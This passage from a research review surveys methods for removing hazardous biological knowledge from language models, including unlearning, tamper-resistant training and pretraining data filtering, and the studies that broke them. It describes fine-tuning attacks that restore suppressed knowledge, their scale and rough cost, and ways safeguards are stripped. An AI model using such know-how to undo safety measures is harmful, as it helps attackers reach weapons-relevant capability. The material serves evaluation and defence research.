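| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

Unlearning also reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, a large loss for a developer whose model competes with others.

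The team also tried a version of TAR that protects refusals and compared it with circuit breaking. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 84.8 percent of the time on the circuit-breaking model, 72.5 percent on the ordinary Llama model and 63.9 percent on the TAR model. Circuit breaking was never meant to survive fine-tuning. Andy Zou, who led the work on it, is a co-author of the TAR paper. He also led the 2023 study that introduced the automated attack Li and colleagues later used to test their unlearned model.

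### The testers

The first large independent test of unlearning came from ETH Zurich and Princeton in September 2024. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge or only hides it, as refusal training does. They counted unlearning as a failure if there was any way to recover a substantial part of the WMDP score, either without changing the model's parameters or by training it on text that has little or nothing to do with the hazardous knowledge. Such text cannot teach the model the answers, so if the model can give them after this training, it had kept the knowledge.

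They applied this standard to RMU, to a general-purpose unlearning method called negative preference optimization (NPO), and to refusal training on the same hazardous subjects. The untreated model, Zephyr-7B, scored 64.4 percent on WMDP's biology questions.

| Treatment | WMDP biology after treatment | After slight further training on harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
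| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

RMU, designed to remove the knowledge, recovered more of its score than plain refusal training did. A little training on hazardous text raised the score slightly more, to 62.4 percent. NPO resisted recovery best but lowered the general knowledge score by 6 percentage points, compared with 1 for RMU.

Unlearning did better than refusal training in one test. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers from the models' intermediate layers, they got 48.2 percent right on the refusal-trained model but only 31.8 percent on the RMU model, which agrees with Li and colleagues' probe results. RMU does disrupt the knowledge while the model runs, but the disruption is easy to reverse. Łucki and colleagues also acknowledge that they gave themselves access to the model's parameters, which RMU's designers had assumed an attacker would not have.

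Tests that retrain a model on a hazardous subject may simply teach it the subject again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, addressed this problem by retraining models on some of the unlearned facts and then asking about others that had no direct connection with them. RMU and two other methods also failed this test. Learning one set of facts should not reveal an unrelated set, so much of the second set must have survived the unlearning.

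In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight removal techniques against a range of existing attacks. They found all eight vulnerable, some much more than others, and concluded that even defenses built to resist tampering "can be easily undone." They released 64 models so that others could study why some removal lasts longer. The team included Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who designed latent adversarial training; Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal, who work at UK AISI; and Domenic Rosati, who had led the design of RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's activations on harmful material toward random noise.

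A Princeton team, with colleagues at Google, examined the defenses RepNoise and TAR most closely. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran the designers' tests on the models they had released. The TAR paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP biology score to about 45 percent. The Princeton researchers ran each attack five times. The designers' figures fell within the range of these runs, but the best run of every attack scored above 60 percent, close to the untreated model. The designers had reported their results correctly, but from too few attempts, since an attacker can try as often as they like and needs to succeed only once.

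For the same reason, Qi and colleagues objected to averaging results across attacks. The first version of the TAR paper reported an average over 28 attacks, and for biology, 20 of the 28 were the same procedure with different settings. A low WMDP score also did not always mean that a model lacked hazardous knowledge. One released TAR model scored about 25 percent in the standard format, no better than guessing, but above 45 percent when the researchers changed the format and judged its full written answers. A later version did not have this weakness but responded badly to harmless biology questions.

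Tamirisa and colleagues investigated and found two mistakes of their own. The training data they had treated as harmless contained a good deal of hazardous material, and a bug in a software library had made their tests less varied than they believed. They cleaned the data, trained new models and reran the tests. Resistance was consistent in nearly all attacks of up to 500 steps but varied from run to run in attacks of 1,000. They had first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but in the revised paper they claim resistance to "hundreds."

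The correction was friendly, and the TAR paper thanks five of the Princeton study's authors for useful discussions. The field was small enough that the people best able to find flaws in a method had often designed a similar one. One of those five, Peter Henderson, had led a 2023 study that trained a model to resist harmful fine-tuning, and TAR builds on the same idea. He and two others from the Princeton study had also worked on the ETH Zurich study.

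### What unlearning can promise

Researchers had meanwhile begun to argue about what unlearning could achieve even if the methods improved. The term comes from privacy research, where it strictly means making a model indistinguishable from one trained without the data in question. A developer worried about weapons has a different goal, which is a model that cannot help to build one. A model trained without a particular set of virology papers meets the privacy standard even if it learned the same facts from textbooks. And a model that writes nonsense about viruses may look safe even though a little training would restore the facts.

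A. Feder Cooper and co-authors examine this mismatch in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (December 2024). They distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output, and argue that neither is a general way to control what a model does. Removing documents does not remove what the model can infer from the remaining ones. They wrote partly for lawyers and policymakers, who might otherwise expect unlearning to settle questions of privacy, copyright and safety.

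*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (January 2025), by Fazl Barez and colleagues, is mainly concerned with knowledge that has both good and bad uses, as in biology and cybersecurity. A model may combine individually harmless facts into something harmful, and removing enough of those facts to prevent this could make it useless to doctors or security staff. The damage RMU did to Zephyr-7B's virology score is a small example. The objection also applies to filtering. Casper and colleagues cite the paper when they list as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

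Better methods could resolve the objection from testers in Zurich and Princeton that existing ones leave the knowledge in place, but Cooper's and Barez's arguments would apply even if removal were perfect. Qi and colleagues wanted researchers to be careful about using the word "unlearning" until they could show that something was gone. Under their proposed test, which TAR and RepNoise both failed, a model has not unlearned a subject if training on data with no information about it brings the ability back.

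The designers mostly replied by defending a narrower claim. Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance "can eventually be circumvented" and should supplement other protections. They exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, because those attackers could train their own model. They also argue that designers can repair weaknesses as they find them. When they added one troublesome type of attack to TAR's training, the average biology score after two longer attacks of that type fell from 58.7 to 29.7 percent. This is a real improvement, but it gives little assurance that TAR would resist attacks its designers have not seen.

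Princeton's researchers accept that a defense can be useful without being unbreakable, as long as its designers say exactly what it resists. They compare it to a rating for home safes, which certifies that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The two camps now largely agree on this. In their March 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues, including Henderson and the circuit-breaking co-authors Dan Hendrycks and Zico Kolter, write that practical techniques can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous." Researchers still disagree about how onerous any given method makes it.

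Newer work builds on the testers' findings. In 2025, Liu's group at Michigan State adapted a training technique that looks for parameters where forgetting persists even if the parameters shift slightly. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the failures to unlearning that adds something to suppress the knowledge instead of erasing it. Its method limits which parameters can change, to protect general knowledge, and stops the model from activating neurons that would act as suppressors. The paper reports that this method resists retraining better than earlier ones. *RepSelect* (2026), which also aims for more durable unlearning, used existing public tests to avoid creating new collections of hazardous text.

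*TamperTest*, a framework built on the UK government's Inspect software, measures a model's safety and general ability throughout a fine-tuning attack, while earlier studies usually measured them only before and after. It combines the results into a single score for the whole attack. This makes it easier to tell a defense that fails at once from one that fails slowly, which matters if a defense can only make an attack harder.

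### EPFL's turn to pretraining

If hazardous knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model, an alternative is to intervene during pretraining. Universities cannot pretrain models near the scale of commercial ones, but they can pretrain small ones. Glarou and Jaggi at EPFL pretrained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters for *DETER*, the November 2026 study that combines filtering with suppression. Each model required one to five graphics processors.

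The researchers chose medicine as the subject to suppress. They began with ordinary filtering. A classifier ranked the documents in a public collection of educational web pages by how medical they were, and the researchers removed the most medical ones until they had cut 20 percent of the text. Then, after every 50 steps of normal pretraining, the model took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text, which made its medical predictions worse. Suppression increased computation by about 2 percent, but it also needed between a third and a half more memory.

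At EPFL, gradient ascent balanced resistance and general performance better than the six alternatives the researchers tried, although the same crude method had made TOFU's models produce gibberish. One likely reason is that the model returns to normal pretraining on ordinary text after each suppression step, which repairs the damage to everything else.

To test the result, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a large collection of biomedical literature, until it predicted such text as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. Mindful of the Princeton findings, they first searched for the fine-tuning settings that worked fastest against each model. The table gives the number of PubMed tokens needed, in millions:

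| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, undoing DETER took about 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Applying RMU after filtering added very little at any size. General ability fell only slightly, but ability in biology fell somewhat more than under filtering alone, as expected for the subject closest to medicine.

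Training algorithms keep a running record of recent adjustments, and DETER keeps separate records for learning and suppression. When the researchers used one shared record instead, the model appeared to have far less medical knowledge at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Similar false successes had misled earlier designers. The shared record also did much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

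Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and they acknowledge that they do not know whether the method would work on knowledge that is actually hazardous, or in larger models. They pretrained each model only once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between runs. They also used gentler suppression at the largest size, which makes the trend across sizes harder to interpret. In a longer attack on the two largest models, DETER had lost its lead over token filtering on medical questions by the end, but it stayed ahead of document filtering.

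The attacks also needed few tokens in absolute terms. Every method failed during the attacks they ran, and the 2.09 million tokens that undid DETER equal about 0.01 percent of the text used to pretrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks used up to 300 million tokens, on models several times larger. The two studies measure recovery differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but an attacker with the resources for the larger attack could easily run the smaller one.

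## The EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford filtering study

By 2025, testers had shown that unlearning methods mostly left hazardous knowledge in place, so the natural alternative was to keep it out of the training data. Companies had the means to try this at full scale but disclosed little about it, and the public studies of filtering used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. The team pretrained one model on unfiltered text and others on text with material related to biological weapons removed. It then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed.

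### Why an open-model lab did the work

EleutherAI is a nonprofit research lab that releases open-weight language models and the software for training and testing them. It released its Pythia models in 2023 for researchers studying how a model changes during training, and the filtering study reused the models' design.

EleutherAI favors open-weight models. In an article on its blog, O'Brien and colleagues argue that such models spread access to AI, keep users' data private and let researchers examine a model directly. They also accept that open models will need better safeguards as they approach the strongest closed ones. They object that most researchers have tried to adapt safeguards designed for models on a company's servers, because anyone with an open model's weights can remove such safeguards by fine-tuning, sometimes by accident. They want safeguards designed for open models from the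 start, and they see leaving worrying data out of training as the first step. According to a note at the top of the article, EleutherAI's partners may not share these views.

EleutherAI already publishes how it trains its models, so it had less to lose than a company by describing a filter in detail. Several companies had said that they filtered pretraining data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had described precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the effect.

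Goldman (2025) reports in the Fortune article *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* that Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, had long been annoyed by the industry's claim that its datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them. A further motive for her was to show repeatedly that this is wrong. The study's filter went through more than 400 million documents. "Having this out in public enables more people to do better," Biderman told Goldman.

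### Who did what

The paper includes a statement of each author's contribution:

| Author | Affiliation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Stella Biderman | EleutherAI | Had the original idea; advised |
| Kyle O'Brien | EleutherAI | Led the filtering and pretraining; corrected the WMDP biology questions |
| Stephen Casper | UK AISI | Led the work on comparison safeguards and the attacks |
| Quentin Anthony | EleutherAI | Technical, logistical and writing support |
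| Tomek Korbak, Robert Kirk, Ishan Mishra | UK AISI | Technical, logistical and writing support |
| Xander Davies | UK AISI and Oxford | Technical, logistical and writing support |
| Geoffrey Irving | UK AISI | Advised |
| Yarin Gal | UK AISI and Oxford | Advised |

O'Brien and Casper are joint first authors and wrote much of the paper. Jai Patel, who is not an author, coordinated the work between EleutherAI and UK AISI. Oxford's role was smaller than its credit suggests, since both Oxford authors also worked at UK AISI.

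The partners divided the work according to their experience. EleutherAI knew how to pretrain models, while Casper, Kirk and Gal had recently worked together on a study of tampering attacks that broke eight removal techniques. Casper had also helped design latent adversarial training, one of the safeguards the team compared with filtering, so the team probably did not neglect the alternatives.

Different people led the work on the defense and the attacks on it, which is better than having one group do both. But the test was not independent, because the lead attacker was also a joint first author of a paper reporting that the defense worked.

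### How the filter works

The filter has two stages. The first checks every document, and the second, which takes more compute, examines only those the first flags.

The first stage checks each document against a list of technical terms from WMDP's biology forget set. The set has 24,453 papers, some of which the team held back to test the filter. A language model extracted the terms and then checked that each was relevant to biological risk. A term stayed on the list only if the forget-set papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its appearances in the biology papers the team had. The filter flags any document containing two or more of the terms. About 92 percent of the web documents passed this stage and needed no further review. This stage costs almost nothing to run because looking up words needs no specialized chips.

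The second stage is a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labeled documents. It processes each flagged document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk contains proxy knowledge. If the estimate for any chunk exceeds the team's threshold of 0.0105, just over 1 percent, the filter removes the whole document.

Pretraining had two phases. In the first, the models read 500 billion tokens of web text. The second, called annealing, was a final 50 billion tokens, half of it new web text and half more specialized material such as scientific papers, Wikipedia and worked examples of following instructions. The team's two main filters differ only in the annealing phase:

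- **Strong filter.** The keyword list alone decides in both phases, and every flagged document goes. This removed 8.42 percent of documents in the first phase and 9.36 percent in the second.
- **Weak filter.** The first phase is the same. In the second, the classifier reviews the flagged documents, which lowered the share removed to 4.96 percent. The team filled the gap with other documents that the keyword list had flagged and the classifier had approved, so that the model would still see about as much science.

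Even the most compute-intensive setup, which used the classifier in both phases, added only 0.83 percent to the computation needed to train a model. A full run of the filter took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

### What the filter removed by mistake

Without the classifier, the keyword list flagged 98 percent of the documents with proxy knowledge in a test set made from the WMDP papers and related material. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that contained such knowledge, was 58 percent. When the team added web documents to the test set, precision fell to 44 percent.

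On ordinary web text, the list is probably much less precise than that. To train the classifier, the team used a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged. According to the published counts, the model labeled only about 11 percent of them as containing proxy knowledge, even though its instructions were to include borderline cases. The strong filter would have removed all 75,000. Results from another version of the filter also suggest that the list is imprecise. That version used the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, so it removed only documents rated more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge. It removed 0.94 percent of first-phase documents, about a ninth of what the keyword list removed.

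The terms help explain this. A random sample of 100 includes the names of dangerous virus families, but also "bioinformatics," "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly."

The classifier corrected some of these mistakes and missed others. Documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing data include:

- a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic
- an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament canceled because of the pandemic
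- a programmer's question about protecting software from copying
- a set of English sentences with French translations, one of them about drought monitoring

The team had trained the classifier only on English text, which may account for the translations.

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they acknowledge that false positives are probably common. They did not measure the error rate on the real training data because that would have meant labeling a very large number of documents. The University of Oxford said in a press announcement, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, that the filter removed "only the relevant materials," but the paper's examples contradict this.

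### What the filtered models knew

Every model had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens. For the models trained on filtered data, the team used some documents twice to make up for the text the filter removed. Because only the data differed, the team could attribute differences between the models to the filter. Each training run took about five days on 128 H100 chips, under a computing contract worth $476,000.

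Filtering lowered the biology scores to chance on one of the team's two corrected tests, the cloze test, where chance is 25 percent. The last column averages four tests of general ability, including MMLU.

| Model | WMDP biology (cloze) | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
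| Classifier in both phases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

"Near chance" describes the cloze results only. On the robust multiple-choice questions, the filtered models stayed at about 34 or 35 percent.

Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests does not explain why the filtered models did worse. The filter could have made them less familiar with the format by also removing practice questions, so the team trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 more documents of multiple-choice questions, after removing any with listed terms. Both models improved by about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them remained.

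Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly lowered it. The higher averages for two of the filtered models come largely from LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The paper also reports a LAMBADA score for the unfiltered model that is nearly 5 points higher than the one used in this table, so the apparent gain is probably noise.

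The team was surprised that discarding nearly a tenth of the documents did so little damage, and concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much. That is reasonable for general ability, but less clear for people who need the neighboring science. The team measured knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP, so this measure doesn't show how filtering affects the subjects a virologist would ask about.

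The models were also weak for their time. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size trained on far more data, scored 72.4 percent. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related science, although the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Maiwald and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of language models with up to 5 billion parameters, in which filtering lowered performance on the unwanted subject more as the models grew. Those models are still much smaller than the ones that companies release.

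### Attacks on the filtered models

The team compared filtering with two safeguards that developers add after pretraining: circuit breaking alone, and circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training. Without tampering, neither approach was clearly better, because circuit breaking gave lower scores on the multiple-choice questions while filtering gave lower scores on the cloze test. Circuit breaking worked better when the team put 16 sample questions with their answers in the prompt. Filtering worked better on average against an automated search for a string of characters that draws out correct answers.

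Fine-tuning revealed differences between them. In the main attack, the team trained each model for two passes through the whole biology forget set, which came to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice adjusting all the parameters and twice training only a small set of added ones.

The circuit-breaking model soon returned to the unfiltered model's score. The filtered models also improved, but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. EleutherAI had defined success as staying below the unfiltered model after the attack.

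The standard is modest because the unfiltered model initially answered only about 36 percent of the cloze questions correctly, and the filtered models started only 10 to 12 points lower.

In a milder attack, the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles that were not chosen for relevance to biological weapons. Circuit breaking failed again, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This is probably because circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the model, where almost any training can bring it back, while a filtered model has much less to recover. The result also matters to ordinary users, because a company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without noticing.

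O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much tampering as the best existing safeguards. They also list the attacks in ten earlier studies, none of which had trained for as long:

| Study | Steps | Examples per step |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 |

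Comparing the attacks by number of steps exaggerates the difference between them, because they use different numbers of examples per step. Multiplying steps by examples per step gives 160,000 examples for the new attack and 64,000 for each of the last two, so the new attack is two and a half times as large.

The comparison also leaves out TAR, the method designed to survive fine-tuning. The team considered it too resource-intensive and delicate, and cited earlier tests in which it failed under attack and damaged the model's fluency. Those results make the omission reasonable, but the safeguards that filtering beat were never good at resisting fine-tuning attacks.

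### What it costs to undo the filter

An attack of ten thousand steps is long by the standards of earlier research, but it costs little to run. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one attack on all the parameters takes close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. They based this on the reported running time for the four attacks, about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Pretraining one of the models took about 15,600 chip-hours, more than a thousand times as much as the attack.

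Maiwald and colleagues describe this $50 as the cost of reversing the safeguard, and write that up to 10,000 steps recovers the lost performance. That goes further than the original results, in which the filtered models still had not caught up after 10,000 steps. Nobody has published the price of a full recovery for these models, but it would probably still be low. An attacker who can run 10,000 steps can also run 50,000, which would cost $250 at the same rate.

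O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wrote that their attack was not very large in absolute terms, and that anyone able to manage 100 steps could almost certainly manage thousands more at little extra cost. They hoped instead that attackers would struggle to get the data. Their own attack used papers that experts had already selected, and making WMDP's datasets and questions had cost over $200,000. They suggested that an attacker starting from nothing might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, and that material on a real weapon would be harder to collect than a harmless proxy.

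This argument has some merit, because someone who doesn't understand a subject will struggle to choose good training material for it. Maiwald and colleagues also acknowledge that their $50 figure depends on already having a suitable dataset, and that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model. But the $200,000 is a poor guide to an attacker's costs, because it also paid for writing and checking thousands of test questions that an attacker doesn't need, and the forget-set papers came from PubMed, a public collection. The argument is stronger for knowledge that is hard to find in public, but nobody has tested it there. The team itself says that the relationship between the effort of building a hazardous dataset and the effect of training on it is not well understood.

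In the University of Oxford's announcement, Casper made a bolder claim than the paper, saying the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." The paper reports that further training did raise the scores, and warns that other attacks could probably extract more. EleutherAI was more careful and chose the term "tamper-resistance" over "tamper-robustness."

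An attacker can also download a model that never had a filter, which is easier than undoing one. Llama 3.1 8B answered 46 percent of the cloze questions correctly, 10 percentage points more than the study's unfiltered model. Filtering one open-weight model therefore adds little protection while equally capable models without a filter remain available. It would matter most for a model more capable than every other open-weight model.

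### Information supplied in the prompt

Many AI systems now search the web and read what they find before answering, which lets them use facts they never learned. The team therefore used its 1,000 questions on paper abstracts to test whether the filtered models could use unfamiliar biology.

The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract in the prompt, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when it was included. The remaining gap may be because the best answers draw on both the abstract and knowledge from training.

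Circuit breaking did much better here. It disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from, so these models often failed to answer even when given the abstract. In models with both safeguards, filtering provided resistance to fine-tuning and circuit breaking provided resistance to supplied text, and these models did best across all the attacks. But no combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract, because fine-tuning removes circuit breaking and the abstract supplies the information that filtering kept out of the training data.

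In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues play down the danger, reasoning that an attacker with a search tool that finds hazardous information could read the results without a model's help. This argument was more convincing for the chatbots of 2025 than it is for current AI agents, which can read many papers, combine their contents and plan the work that follows. The abstract test was also easy, since each abstract contained the answer to its question. It showed that filtered models can look up an answer in a short passage, which is much easier than using a body of research to solve a practical problem.

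The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a model without the hazardous knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get help that the company withholds from everyone else, without the company needing a second model.

### Why filtering works for facts but not for toxicity

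Two 2025 studies by other researchers had recently found that filtering could make models less safe. Pratyush Maini, also the lead author of TOFU, led one, and Kenneth Li led the other. Both studies removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, some of the filtered models were easier to prompt into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. Both teams suspected that a model has to learn what harmful behavior is in order to avoid it.

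O'Brien and colleagues ran attacks on two of Maini's models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. One had been trained on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. The team measured how often each model complied with harmful requests and how useful its answers were. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and much more vulnerable to prompts that showed it examples of compliance. Circuit breaking worked well on both models.

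They explain the difference by separating knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. Being rude, or agreeing to a harmful request, takes no precise information. A model that has learned ordinary language already has most of what it needs to be rude, and it can learn the rest from a few examples. But explaining how a virus adapts to a new host takes exact details that appear in a small share of documents, so a developer who removes those documents removes most of the model's chances to learn them.

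This explanation fits the results, including those of a separate 2025 study that suppressed knowledge in models of up to 500 million parameters, but it is still a hypothesis. The biology models and Maini's models differed in size, training data and safety training as well as in what their developers had filtered out, and nobody in these studies filtered both facts and propensities from the same model. If the explanation is right, filtering could make a model ignorant of how to build a weapon, but it would not make the model unwilling to help someone who supplied the instructions.

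### Follow-up work in 2026

The team released its models so that others could test them. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the page for the main unfiltered model, lists 18 models. Many come with copies saved at intervals during training, including 101 for each model from the first phase. Researchers can use these copies to compare two models that differ only in their data and look for where they diverge. As a precaution, the team did not release its dataset of filtered pretraining text. A version of the paper appeared in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference.

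EleutherAI had asked outsiders to look for conditions under which filtering was less durable than its own experiments suggested. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues reported in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one can disappear or reverse under a different test set-up. Their experiments were much shorter than the original attack, and they limit their conclusion to those runs. The result is still a reason to treat the 10,000-step figure as the outcome of one kind of attack rather than a fixed property of the model.

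*DETER*, which Glarou and Jaggi tested on smaller models, starts from the criticism that filtering gives a model no direct instruction about the unwanted subject. The model's knowledge of the subject then depends on what it learns from the remaining documents, which developers can only guess at in advance, even when they filter carefully. The suppression steps in *DETER* are meant to supply that instruction, but nobody has yet tried them on models as large as EleutherAI's or on the biology in WMDP.

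## Government institutes and filtering in biological models

UK AISI joined the EleutherAI study as a partner, and in October 2026 it published a filtering study, written mostly by its own staff, on models that predict proteins instead of words. Filtering matters more for these models than for chatbots because their developers have few other safeguards.

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is a research organization within the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It tests advanced models before and after release, informs ministers and allied governments about the risks, and researches safeguards. Its main subjects include cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot require a company to filter training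 data or stop one from releasing a model.

The AI Security Institute's website lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The government has backed the institute with £360 million in total, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package includes £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The lab's announced purpose does not include work on the knowledge contained in AI models.

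The institute's parent department, DSIT, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. These tests reveal little about filtering, which happens long before a model reaches a tester. Accounts differ on how much the institute learns about training. Its website mentions "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The Star reports that its researchers get no information about how the top models are trained. If the newspaper is right, the institute can measure the knowledge in a company's model but cannot check what the company removed from its training data. To study filtering properly, the institute has to train models itself or work with someone who does.

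It has taken three roles in this research:

- **Partner.** Its staff contributed to the 2025 study of tampering attacks and to *Deep Ignorance*.
- **Lead author.** Seven of the 12 authors of the protein study work there, including two of the four joint first authors.
- **Adviser.** It briefs governments and tells companies about weaknesses in their safeguards. Xander Davies, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, leads a team that tries to get forbidden answers out of companies' models and passes the results back to the companies.

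The AI Security Institute also tracks how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It found that recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. As the gap narrows, safeguards that work only on a company's own servers protect for less time, which makes safeguards that survive in open models more valuable.

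### The US center and other national institutes

The nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. By late October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Star puts the center's 2026 budget at about $10 million, roughly a ninth of UK AISI's annual funding.

The center's position is unsettled. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November the Associated Press said the center's staff were informally reporting to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center has no permanent leader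 and has stopped publishing its research.

The US center has no known study of removal, and its closest published contribution is to testing. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of the risks AI models pose in chemistry, made through a partnership with the center. The test is meant to help government agencies judge those risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such a test could eventually help researchers measure removal in chemistry, the field WMDP covers least.

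Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also set up institutes. None of them is known to have led a removal study either, though a full search of their publications might find one. Unpublished work could also exist, since even UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. But on the public record, UK AISI is the only national institute with a substantial part in this research.

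### Why makers of biological models filter

A protein is a chain of molecules called amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. The training algorithm hides some of the letters, and the model learns which sequences tend to occur in working proteins by predicting them. Genomic models learn from DNA in much the same way. Scientists use both kinds of model to study disease and design drugs, but the models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

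Most chatbot safeguards are a poor fit for biological models. A protein model takes in a sequence and returns numbers or another sequence, so it never receives a plain-language request that it could refuse. A developer that publishes the weights also can't screen what users do. Filtering the training data is one of the few measures that still works after someone downloads the model. It is simpler than in language models because public databases already label most sequences by organism, so developers don't have to decide, for example, whether a news article about a pandemic counts as virology.

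Two prominent developers have filtered their data:

- **Evo 2**, a genomic model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals, plants and fungi.
- **ESM3-open**, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

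*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from GovAI, an AI policy research group, describes the aim of filtering as making a model worse at hazardous tasks while keeping it useful for legitimate ones. It adds that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them outright.

In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI found safeguards on 1.4 percent of the notable biological models that are not large language models, compared with 95 percent of leading language models. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford and other universities that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. Evo 2 and ESM3-open are therefore among the more careful releases, and a weakness in their safeguards doesn't make them worse than the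 many models that have none.

### BioRiskEval and the Evo 2 filter

In October 2025, researchers from Scale AI, Princeton, the University of Maryland, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published BioRiskEval, a set of tests for biological models. Many of them had also worked on WMDP or the attacks on unlearning. They include Nathaniel Li and Dan Hendrycks from the WMDP team, Zora Che, who led the tampering study, and Boyi Wei and Peter Henderson, who had worked on both the ETH Zurich and Princeton tests.

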